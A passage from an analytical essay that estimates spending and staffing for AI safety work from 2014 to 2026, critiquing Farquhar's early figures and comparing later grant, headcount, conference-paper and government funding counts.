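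Farquhar pointed out that several researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised his estimate of total spending without necessarily raising output. He thought that moving from a lightly funded non-profit job to OpenAI might raise a researcher's cost in the estimate about tenfold. That could be true of someone living on a small grant, but not of someone at MIRI, which was already spending about $250,000 per researcher. Farquhar acknowledged that the same person might also be ten times as valuable at DeepMind, where the most capable systems were.

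### Figures that do not match

Farquhar's article forecasts two different totals for 2017, $10.5 million in the text and $9.09 million in the table. Most of the gap comes from CFAR, which Farquhar left out of the table because he did not have its 2017 budget. He assumed $1 million for it when he drew his charts. Adding this to the table's total gives $10.09 million, which leaves about $0.4 million unexplained. The table's rows also add up to $9.06 million, not the stated $9.09 million.

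Farquhar's treatment of CFAR makes growth look faster than it was. He counted almost none of its spending in 2015 or 2016, although it spent $920,000 in 2015, and then counted $1 million for 2017. There was a reason for the change, since CFAR had recently announced that it would focus more directly on AI, but an organisation that changes its stated purpose doesn't bring new money into the field as a new donor does. Growth from $6.56 million to $10.5 million is 60%. Leaving CFAR out of both years, and using the table's total for 2017, gives 39%.

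Even that was a loose guess. Farquhar had not asked the new research centres how fast they could hire. He also left out the next round of FLI grants and a centre that the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning.

In the published table, spending on outreach rises from $0.17 million in 2016 to $1.10 million in 2017, while spending on ethics falls slightly. In the spreadsheet, the ethics lines add up to $0.17 million and $1.10 million, and the outreach lines to $0.18 million and $0.16 million, so Farquhar almost certainly swapped the two rows. The $1 million expected in 2017 was for the ethics of AI at Carnegie Mellon and for the new Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The swap doesn't affect the totals, but a donor who relied on the table would have thought that outreach was about to get six times as much money. In the text, Farquhar says that little work focused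 on outreach and that it might be worth doing more.

The article also mentions more than 50 organisations with AI safety programmes in 2016. The spreadsheet has 45 lines, one of which has no spending until 2017. Several organisations appear more than once, including Stanford with four lines and MIRI and Carnegie Mellon with three each, which leaves 33 different names. Farquhar may have known of others whose budgets he could not find, but "more than 50" makes the field sound broader than his data show. Most of the 33 were universities where one or two researchers had a small FLI grant.

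Another mismatch affects Farquhar's advice. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016 and that non-technical work had not kept up with the field, but in his table strategy spending grew by 61% that year, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million. All non-technical spending grew from $0.93 million to $1.90 million, slightly faster than technical spending. Non-technical work did lag between 2014 and 2016 as a whole, when technical spending grew almost fivefold and non-technical spending a little more than doubled.

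### How far the total could move

Since so many of the entries are uncertain, it helps to see how much the 2016 total changes under different assumptions.

| Change to the 2016 count | Effect, $ million | New total, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers cost $600,000 each | +1.60 | 8.16 |
| All of CFAR's budget counts | +0.88 | 7.44 |
| *Both increases* | +2.48 | 9.04 |
| FHI's $0.70 million does not count | −0.70 | 5.86 |
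| DeepMind's new hires count only from their arrival | −0.62 | 5.94 |
| MIRI's FLI grant counts once | −0.09 | 6.47 |
| *All three reductions* | −1.41 | 5.15 |

Doubling the cost of company researchers to $600,000 each has the largest effect, though that is more than DeepMind's accounts suggest for an average employee. The effect would be smaller if combined with the lower figure for staff time at DeepMind, because the higher rate would apply to fewer people.

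The CFAR row uses its 2015 spending of $920,000 in place of a 2016 figure, minus the $40,000 that Farquhar had already counted. Counting the whole budget as AI safety spending is generous. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* explains its grant to CFAR of $1,035,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in workshops that brought people into the effective altruism community. CFAR had helped MIRI recruit researchers and wanted to bring more people into work on AI risk. But $720,000 of the grant was for improving the organisation, and $120,000 was for a summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers. Open Philanthropy also worried that the workshops might mainly attract people with no background in AI.

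Removing FHI's entire $0.70 million overcorrects, because some of it paid for research on AI. The DeepMind reduction is the best supported of the three, because Farquhar himself reported when the new staff arrived.

Estimated spending for 2016 ranges from about $5.2 million to $9.0 million. Farquhar's figure is in the lower half of that range, and his errors partly offset each other. The range corresponds to scores of about 8.1 to 8.6 on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, so no plausible correction to his entries would have changed a donor's view of how neglected the field was.

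A different definition could change the total much more. Farquhar counted only $0.45 million of the roughly $11 million that OpenAI spent in its first year. OpenAI's founders set it up partly to make AI safer, so someone might argue for counting the full $11 million, which would bring the 2016 total to about $17 million.

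## Company teams, university research and counts of people

Farquhar could include company researchers in his 2016 count because there were few enough to consider one by one. Most later estimates add up grants instead, because the large funders publish theirs. Those grant lists leave out what Google pays its own safety researchers, what universities pay professors who study reliable machine learning, and what governments pay staff at places such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

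### Safety research under other names

In 2020, a member of the effective altruism movement tried to estimate how much universities contribute to AI safety. Totals like Farquhar's $9.09 million for 2017 had helped convince this person that AI safety was the best thing to work on, but those totals left out the many academics who study related subjects for other reasons.

The argument depends on two overlaps. Some research meant to make AI more capable also makes today's systems safer. Robustness research does both, because a system that breaks when its input is slightly noisy is unsafe and less useful. Some research on today's systems should also help when AI is far more advanced. Transparency research, which tries to show what a trained system has learned and what its objective is, was a popular academic subject in 2020. It was also a core part of six of the eleven proposals for aligning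 advanced AI that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

The author started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then used a formula for the share of their work that was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C = share of AI work that is on capabilities
- CS = share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety
- S = share of AI work that is on short-term safety
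- SL = share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety

The last step cuts the result by 80%, on the assumption that adjacent work does a fifth as much good as work aimed directly at advanced AI.

With 90,000 researchers and invented percentages of 90% for C, 5% for CS, 2% for S and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 people, who count as 117 after the 80% cut. A review of explicit AI safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, so the two groups would contribute about equally. In the author's own model, academics also contributed on the same order of magnitude as everyone who worked explicitly on AI safety.

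Both terms contain SL, so the result is proportional to it. If SL were 1%, the result would fall from 117 people to 12, and if it were 30%, it would rise to 351. Nobody has measured SL. The author was confident that the academic contribution was notable, but not confident in any particular figure, and later said that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

Some of the author's choices made the academic contribution look smaller. The model leaves out companies and every field except computer science. It also leaves out the best-known university groups, such as Russell's centre at Berkeley, because the author counted them as explicit safety work.

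The more serious weakness is that the model counts people, not results. As a check, the author listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades. The 2019 review found about 50 paper-sized pieces of explicit safety research in a single year, and the author thought two of those were more significant than the nine. One critic replied that this hardly fits a model in which the two groups contribute about equally. The author answered that the nine were only those that came to mind, which is fair but leaves the model with little support from actual research.

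### Whether adjacent research helps

The same critic thought explicit safety researchers had done about 70% of the valuable work, because people with other goals rarely solve the core problems. In the invented example, that would raise the discount from 80% to 92%. Another reader thought research done without advanced AI in mind might be anywhere from 10% to 98% less useful. The 585 people would then count as anywhere from 527 down to 12.

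Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, is a good case for the sceptics. One reply pointed out that nobody can write a specification for "recognises kittens", let alone for "doesn't manipulate us", so such properties can't yet be proved. Another reader, who had listed about 30 methods for explaining AI decisions, thought that at least 90% of explainability research did very little to reveal how the models work. Much of it produces plausible explanations after the fact, which raise users' trust whether or not the system deserves it. Farquhar excluded both verification and transparency, and these objections make his decision look better than it would from a headcount alone.

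However, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave an example of why people outside AI safety have a commercial reason to work on alignment. If engineers train a cleaning robot only to minimise dust, it may throw out dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so its makers have to solve a small version of the alignment problem before they can sell it. But a method that works for a cleaning robot may fail for a system that is smarter than its supervisors.

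A donor also has to ask what would happen without the donation. Academic robustness research will go ahead whatever safety donors do, and it lowers the value of their next dollar only if it solves problems that dollar would have helped solve. Debate and amplification, two proposed ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, are substitutes, so progress on one makes the other less urgent. Robustness and alignment, however, are probably both necessary. Robust systems are not much help if they have the wrong goals, so a large academic robustness field could make alignment research more valuable.

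Adjacent research can also do harm. One reply argued that explicit safety research nearly always advances safety more than capabilities, while mainstream AI research is neutral or advances capabilities more. Counting the people who do either kind of work treats both as positive contributions.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed with the central argument but noted that most causes get help from adjacent research. For example, universities employ many people who study animals, but few people would say this means animal welfare isn't neglected. So adjacent research should lower the priority of AI safety only if AI safety gets more of it than other causes do. The 2020 author also concluded that the priority of AI safety probably would not change.

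Spending on academic work is also hard to estimate. In 2023, an analyst estimated that academics contributed between $220,000 and $64 million a year, not counting work funded by effective altruist donors. The low figure includes only academics in the effective altruism movement, while the high figure also includes adjacent researchers outside it. The two figures differ by a factor of about 290, or nearly five points on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale. The analyst settled on $1 million, plus $10 million a year from a two-year programme at the US National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of that programme's $20 million, so adding the whole programme to Open Philanthropy's grants counts that $5 million twice.

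### Safety's share of AI papers

Counting papers avoids guessing how many academics do relevant work, although someone still has to decide which papers are relevant. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, trained a machine-learning model to find AI safety articles in a database of hundreds of millions of academic articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. The number published each year grew by 312% over that period. The count excludes articles published only in Chinese and companies' unpublished research.

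ETO used a deliberately broad definition of AI safety that includes security and related concerns. For example, its company ranking for 2019 to 2024 lists 93 AI safety articles from Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, where the cut-off is 76 articles, but both publish much of their research on their own websites, which a database of academic articles can easily miss. Universities publish far more than companies, with 646 articles from Carnegie Mellon and 588 from Tsinghua, compared with 326 from Microsoft.

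A narrower count from 2026 covers the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model used titles and abstracts to assign each of 55,794 accepted papers to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
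| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2019 to 2023, the safety share at these conferences was 0.9%, about half of ETO's figure for nearly the same years. One likely reason is that the conference count classifies fairness and much of explainability separately from safety. Under this stricter definition, the share has grown more than fivefold since 2023.

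The researchers who counted the conference papers also searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for known safety organisations and funders. They found a connection for 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 they could check in 2026. They estimate that the search missed about 10% of affiliations, too few to change the result much. About five in six recent safety papers at these conferences therefore have no visible tie to the organisations and funders that grant-based estimates cover. The 2020 author had predicted that ordinary academic research might one day overtake the explicit safety community, and it now has by number of papers.

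Whether it has done so by value is much less clear. The classifier judged a paper's topic, not whether the paper would help to prevent a catastrophe, and the people who built it had found language models poor at judging that. The papers also cluster in a few areas. Between 2019 and 2026, 657 were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) and 298 were on resisting inputs designed to fool a model. Only 9 were on control, which aims to keep people safe even if an AI system is working against them. Control researchers publish a lot outside conferences, so 9 understates their output, but a fast-growing field can still have neglected parts.

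### What company safety teams cost

The analyst who priced academic research in 2023 also built a model for four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller start-up. The formula is simple:

annual cost = number of safety staff × average salary × 2

The doubling covers payroll taxes, health insurance, offices, travel and computing. The analyst based it on the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total spending was 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on AI models. The analyst's model gives $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million), 20 times Farquhar's figure for company research in 2016.

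The $32 million figure estimates the cost of running the same teams as nonprofits, and the companies may have spent much more. Using MIRI's ratio would lower the estimate to about $26 million and using Redwood's would raise it to $53 million, so changing the multiplier alone moves the estimate across most of the stated range. The analyst thought the figure was probably conservative, because companies like OpenAI use much more computing power than nonprofits do. If a researcher earns $300,000 and uses $1 million of computing a year, estimating the total cost as twice the salary leaves out more than half of it.

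Staff numbers have since risen. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) published *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a column about how few people work on making AI safe. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her count as about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Roughly 200 of them are listed at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 at the other two companies.

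Mentat also points out that the count doesn't define a safety role. Alignment researchers, policy staff and people who deal with abusive users do very different jobs. A list of AI safety organisations from September 2025 gives much lower numbers: 25 people at OpenAI, 40 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. OpenAI is unlikely to have gone from 25 safety staff to 200 in six months, so most of the difference probably comes from who is counted as safety staff. The list's compiler looked for teams working full-time on safety, partly by reading the companies' research agendas, and accepted that the figures might be too low.

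The estimated cost depends heavily on which count is used. Metz reported in 2018 that salaries for AI specialists at big companies started at about $300,000, which the doubling rule raises to $600,000 per person. At that rate, the 105 people on the 2025 list would cost $63 million a year, and Olson's 373 would cost $224 million, seven times the 2023 estimate. Both figures are probably too low, because pay has probably risen since 2018 and doubling a salary does not cover much computing.

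Safety's share of total staff is a poor guide to how these companies divide their research. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open positions and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Job adverts suggest where a company is growing, though they don't show who already works there. If a company with 50 safety researchers among 1,000 staff hires 500 salespeople, its safety share falls from 5% to 3.3%, even though its research has not changed.

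Counting publications avoids that problem but has others. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. A language model classified each one as safety work or not, based on its title. OpenAI did better than its reputation suggests, and its safety share was rising. But the margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, and a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in a list of papers. DeepMind's share is probably the best indicator of how researchers spend their time, because its list of papers is less selective.

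The labs also contribute to projects that other people lead. In the conference count, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers, but its researchers appeared on 107.

### Headcounts from 2019 to 2026

Farquhar's article implied 11 to 14 full-time technical researchers at four organisations at the end of 2016. Later counts are larger, but they measure different things.

| Date | People | What the count covers |
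|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 110 | Researchers whose safety work appeared in a review of that year |
| 2020 | 37 | Full-time researchers among 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site |
| 2022 | About 400 | 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents |
| September 2025 | About 1,100 | 620 technical and 489 non-technical full-time equivalents |
| March 2026 | About 373 | Full-time safety staff at four companies, according to Olson |

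The figures for 2022 and 2025 are the easiest to compare, because the analyst behind the company cost model made both. For the 2025 count, the analyst searched the web with the help of an AI research tool, then visited each organisation's website and estimated how many of its staff worked on safety. Technical staff roughly doubled in three years, growing about 27% a year. A curve fitted to the 2022 data had predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, so the field grew faster than expected.

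Non-technical staff grew almost fivefold, partly because governments set up new offices. The 2025 list includes 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US government's AI standards centre. These 135 people are 12% of the total, and their salaries would not appear in a list of philanthropic grants.

The total counts people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. The list had 10 technical staff at Russell's centre at Berkeley, but someone from the centre reported about 18. It had 25 people at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there said that perhaps only a quarter of them worked on risks from advanced AI. Readers also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. The list has two entries for the training and research organisation Apart Research, one with 10 people and one with 40,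 so it probably counts some people twice. It includes non-technical staff for OpenAI and DeepMind but none for Anthropic.

The critics mostly expected the omissions to outweigh the double-counting, and the conference papers support that view. Hundreds of people now write safety papers without belonging to an organisation on any such list. Many of them presumably work on safety only part of the time, so counting them would add fewer full-time equivalents than people. If Olson's 373 replaced the 2025 list's figures for the big labs, the total would rise from about 1,100 to about 1,400.

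Counts that weight people by ability can differ greatly from plain headcounts. One person who had kept spreadsheets of safety organisations guessed that about 55% of the effective altruism movement's safety talent worked at Anthropic, which has less than 4% of the staff on the 2025 list. Another reader doubted the 55%, and there is no agreed way to measure talent. But if a few dozen people do most of the important work, the total of 1,100 people is a poor measure of how much is getting done.

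### Why money and headcount diverge

When a researcher changes jobs, the field can grow, shrink or stay the same size, depending on the measure. Suppose a safety researcher earning $150,000 at a nonprofit leaves for a safety job at a company that pays $500,000, and the nonprofit doesn't hire a replacement. Under the doubling rule, the cost of employing this person rises from $300,000 to $1 million. Total spending rises by $700,000, grant spending falls by $300,000, and the number of safety researchers stays the same.

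On 80,000 Hours' scale, 100 full-time staff get the same score as $10 million a year, which assumes that each person costs $100,000. At $600,000 per person, Olson's 373 people would score 6.9 by headcount but 5.3 by their total cost of $224 million. The lower score is the one used, so higher salaries make AI safety look less neglected.

A company may pay more because the researcher is better, or because the work requires access to its most advanced models. But if it pays more only because its rivals do, the extra money buys no extra safety research. In that case, headcount is a better measure than spending of how much work people are already doing, though spending is still the better guide to what more work would cost.

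### Where safety work ends and product work begins

Estimates of AI safety spending depend heavily on whether the definition includes work such as training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. A hypothetical team of ten might spend $6 million a year on this. They would collect requests for things like racist jokes and bomb-making instructions, ask people to rate the chatbot's replies, and train it to give replies like the highly rated ones. Companies use the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make chatbots more helpful generally. OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety teams also worked on it together, in a collaboration that Dewey praised in 2017.

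Farquhar's rule would count only people explicitly trying to prevent an existential catastrophe. If two of the ten work on refusals to help with biological weapons for that reason, $1.2 million would go into the safety total. An analyst who counts by department would include the full $6 million if the team belongs to the safety department and nothing if it belongs to the product department. The classifier for conference papers would probably label a paper on the training method as AI safety and one on racist jokes as ethics and fairness.

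Whether work counts as safety research can also depend on when it is done. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that a classification by Delaney and colleagues covers only technical safety research done before deployment. That would include a study of how to train a chatbot to refuse requests, but not one of how users get around its refusals after release.

A donor might leave out the whole team on the grounds that the company would have paid for it anyway. Companies want to avoid failures like that of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 because users had got it to post racist messages. The same reasoning applies outside the big labs. One engineer who installs AI systems in hospital radiology clinics described building extra models to check that each scan shows the right part of the body. This robustness research directly affects patients, but none of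 the AI safety totals include it.

Refusal training may also protect people from today's chatbots without doing much about more advanced AI. The method depends on people telling good replies from bad ones. If a future system proposes thousands of lines of code that its raters can't follow, their ratings won't show whether the code is safe. A 2023 critique of the field predicted that the method would fail in such cases and argued that researchers needed other ways to supervise these systems. On that view, a company could spend much more on refusals while the problem of supervising advanced AI stayed neglected.

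The right figure therefore depends on what a donor wants to fund. A donor interested in catastrophic risks as a whole would most sensibly enter $1.2 million and count the other eight people's work in the tractability estimate, where 80,000 Hours puts indirect effort. A donor considering more refusal training should count the full $6 million, because all ten people are already doing that work.

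## Later estimates of grant money, from 2017 to 2026

In February 2017, Farquhar forecast that the whole field would spend $9.09 million that year. In March, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million in general support. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built from 323 dated events, puts Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety at $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. (The 2016 figure matches Farquhar's total for the whole field only by coincidence.)

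Most later estimates, unlike Farquhar's count, come from funders' lists of grants. These lists put each grant under a heading the funder chose and show its full amount in the year it was awarded, so the estimates measure money promised rather than money spent.

### From $40 million in 2019 to $111 million in 2024

80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that effective altruist donors spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* put spending in 2020 at $10 million to $50 million.

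Hilton (2022), in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. But in a footnote, Hilton wrote that even if companies spent only $1 billion a year on making AI more capable, this would be around 100 times the spending on reducing risks. That ratio implies safety spending of around $10 million, the bottom of Ord's range, whereas $50 million would give a ratio of 20.

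The higher figure, $50 million a year, fits Hilton's headcount better than $10 million does. He estimated that about 300 people worked directly on the problem in 2022, which works out to $167,000 each at the higher figure and $33,000 each at the lower one. But his 90% confidence interval for the headcount ran from 100 to 1,500, so this is a weak check. 80,000 Hours' newer profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, argues that the problem is neglected using staff numbers instead of money. 80,000 Hours now thinks that a few thousand people work on major risks from AI.

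Stephen McAleese, who built the model of what company safety teams cost, also went through the funders' grant databases. His definition in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) is close to Farquhar's. He counted research on risks from advanced AI, but not work on fairness, privacy or jobs. His grant totals also leave out company teams.

McAleese found about $117 million of grants in 2022:

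- $73 million from Open Philanthropy
- $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange
- $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn
- $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and small projects

FTX went bankrupt that November, and the bankruptcy process forced some recipients to return money. In 2023 the other three funds gave about $80 million, so total grants from these sources fell by almost a third.

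McAleese updated his article in January 2025 with a count for 2024:

| Funder | $ million in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 |
| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 |
| Manifund | 1.5 |
| Other | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **111.2** |

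About a fifth of this came from sources other than the usual donors. OpenAI paid for the Fast Grants, a one-off programme for outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund's money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

The SFF entry may be much too low. McAleese found $19.86 million of SFF grants for all causes in 2024 and counted two-thirds of that as AI safety, but SFF's own chart shows $41 million for that year. Two-thirds of $41 million would be $27 million, which would raise the total to about $125 million.

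Predictions for 2024 were worse. One reader of the article had projected $189 million, or $139 million without the $50 million for company teams and a UK government taskforce. The largest error was about the Future of Life Institute, which had received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million on paper in 2021. The reader assumed the institute would give away $30 million a year, but McAleese's estimate for 2024 was $5 million.

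The biggest uncertainty is how much Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave in 2024. It has published two figures, which differ from each other and from McAleese's. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million for technical AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) gives $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training and supporting people who may go on to work on the problem. The highest of the three figures is 3.7 times the lowest.

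### The 2026 bulletin

Manifund, an online platform where people post projects and donors fund them, keeps a regularly updated list of the field's funders. The 1 November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has two columns of money, which add up as follows:

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 expected, $ million | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's forecast |
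| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from unpublished grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a job page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | Target in a job advert |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
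| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, extended to December |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | One year of a longer pledge |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants so far, extended to December |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left by the Long-Term Future Fund |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The expected total for 2026 is 3.3 times the 2025 total. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the expected 2026 total.

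In the July edition, Coefficient Giving's figure rose from $400 million to $1 billion in 2026, Longview's from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation's from zero to $250 million. The 2026 entries in that edition also totaled about $1.8 billion, because later changes cancelled out. Longview's figure was cut by $150 million, while Astralis was added at $100 million and the figures for several smaller funders were raised.

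The change to Longview's figure shows how uncertain some of these numbers are. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* for July used the all-time total on Longview's website, which had grown from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that half-year increase gives roughly $350 million for the year. But Longview's stated target for 2026 was $200 million, and grants can easily be concentrated in one half of a year.

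Coefficient Giving's $1 billion figure is better supported. In September 2026, the organization reported that it was on track to commit more than that amount to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. It reported committing $352 million in August alone, slightly more than the $351 million it committed to the same work in all of 2025. Its forecast had changed quickly since March, when its CEO warned in a letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

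Outsiders can't easily check most of the $1 billion. By mid-October, the two Coefficient Giving funds that Manifund tracks had listed only $287 million of grants for 2026. The lists omitted $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research.

Manifund's $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has the weakest basis of the large entries. In June the foundation planned to invest over $1 billion in a year across all its programmes, which include medical research, and was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience". By November it had not published a list of the resilience grants. In late September, the news site Inside Philanthropy reported that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes. That is less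 than Manifund's estimate for AI safety alone, though the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements.

### Double-counting and loose definitions

Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and makes small grants. If BlueDot regrants part of it, that money appears under Coefficient Giving in 2025 and again under BlueDot in 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and sent most of it through Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several donors share evaluators.

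Even if all of BlueDot's $11 million is regranting, these overlaps come to less than $17 million, or under 1% of the total. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main funders, could be a larger source of overlap. In 2026 he also put $29 million into SFF's main round and planned to give up to $10 million through Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient Giving's $1 billion includes those gifts, the overlap rises to about $56 million, or 3%. Longview mostly advises other donors, some of whom may appear elsewhere in the table, but nobody has published enough detail to tell.

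Loose definitions of AI safety matter more, because they can count money for other work. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give to all its causes, which include animal welfare and democracy. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that about 86% of the money in SFF's recommended grants went to AI, but not all of that is safety research. For example, one of Tallinn's priorities for SFF is healthcare technology that uses AI.

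Figures for Longview Philanthropy's giving in 2025 vary. Longview reported directing over $50 million to work on catastrophic risks, including nuclear weapons. A staff member later cited over $60 million, which Manifund uses as its figure for AI safety, and a job advert listed over $75 million for all of Longview's giving.

A cautious total for 2026 is about $1.49 billion, two-thirds of it from Coefficient Giving. This total leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, which has not yet published its grants, and removes $17 million of overlaps. It counts half of Macroscopic's limit, 86% of SFF's grants, and only the $60 million that Astralis had raised by August. It is a fifth lower than the full 2026 total but still more than twice the full 2025 total.

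The 2025 column is also incomplete. Manifund gave no figure for Astralis that year, though Astralis raised and gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The table also omits the Future of Life Institute's $7.1 million of grants. Both omissions make the increase from 2025 to 2026 look larger than it was.

The 2026 figures also leave out some new money. In October, Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year by Nvidia's own valuation, though it probably costs Nvidia less to provide. Mercor, a company that supplies experts and data for AI training, pledged $5 million. Both are newer funders, which partly answers a remark in the July bulletin that all of the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

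Pierre Chuzeville (2026) used a much stricter definition to model future donations in *AI safety philanthropic capital*. He put 2025 funding for "strict AI safety" at $220 million, 39% of the $566 million in Manifund's table.

Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants. *Announcing Trace* gave its total as $2.8 billion in August 2026, and by November the total was $3.5 billion. Trace covers grants from all years and its staff keep adding old ones, so the increase does not mean that donors gave $700 million in between. The staff also enter rough totals, which Manifund calls best guesses, for funds that don't report their grants, and they rely mostly on AI to label each grant by cause. Trace is useful for looking up who funded an organisation, but its total does not measure annual spending.

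### Government money

None of the totals in the bulletin include governments. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* has the following amounts for government bodies:

| Government body | $ million |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 159 |
| ARIA, a British research agency | 74 |
| Canada | 36.5 |
| US National Science Foundation | 20 |
| Australia | 19.7 |
| **Total** | **309** |

These are announced sums, and some cover several years. In April 2023, the UK government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, but did not make clear how many years the money would last. The National Science Foundation's $20 million includes Open Philanthropy's $5 million.

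If governments spend the remaining $304 million evenly from 2023 to 2026, they will spend $76 million a year. That would add 13% to the bulletin's total for 2025 and 4% to its total for 2026. The true figure is probably higher because the list is incomplete. For example, it has no amount for the European AI Office.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* also claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this is true only of the grants in its dataset. The grants it itemises for 2024 to mid-2026, from governments and philanthropists together, total about $335 million, while Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 2025. Government announcements are few, large and easy to find, so a hand-built dataset will tend to include a larger share of them than of philanthropic grants.

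Government money is also getting harder to separate from company and philanthropic money. The £27 million for the UK's Alignment Project comes from a pool of funders that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also contributed, and both are in Manifund's table. No one has published how much each funder gave. Adding the full £27 million to the bulletin's total as government money would therefore count some philanthropy twice and attribute company money to the state.

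In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation now run a joint programme called AI Forge. It funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness through one-year awards of about $1.5 million. Ten awards would cost $15 million, as much as the government's share of the earlier programme.

### The estimates from 2014 to 2026

The table below lists the main estimates in order. They cover different things, so the last column matters as much as the amounts.

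| Year | $ million | Source | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | Farquhar | Work done that year, technical and non-technical, company teams included |
| 2015 | 3.28 | Farquhar | Same |
| 2016 | 6.56 | Farquhar | Same |
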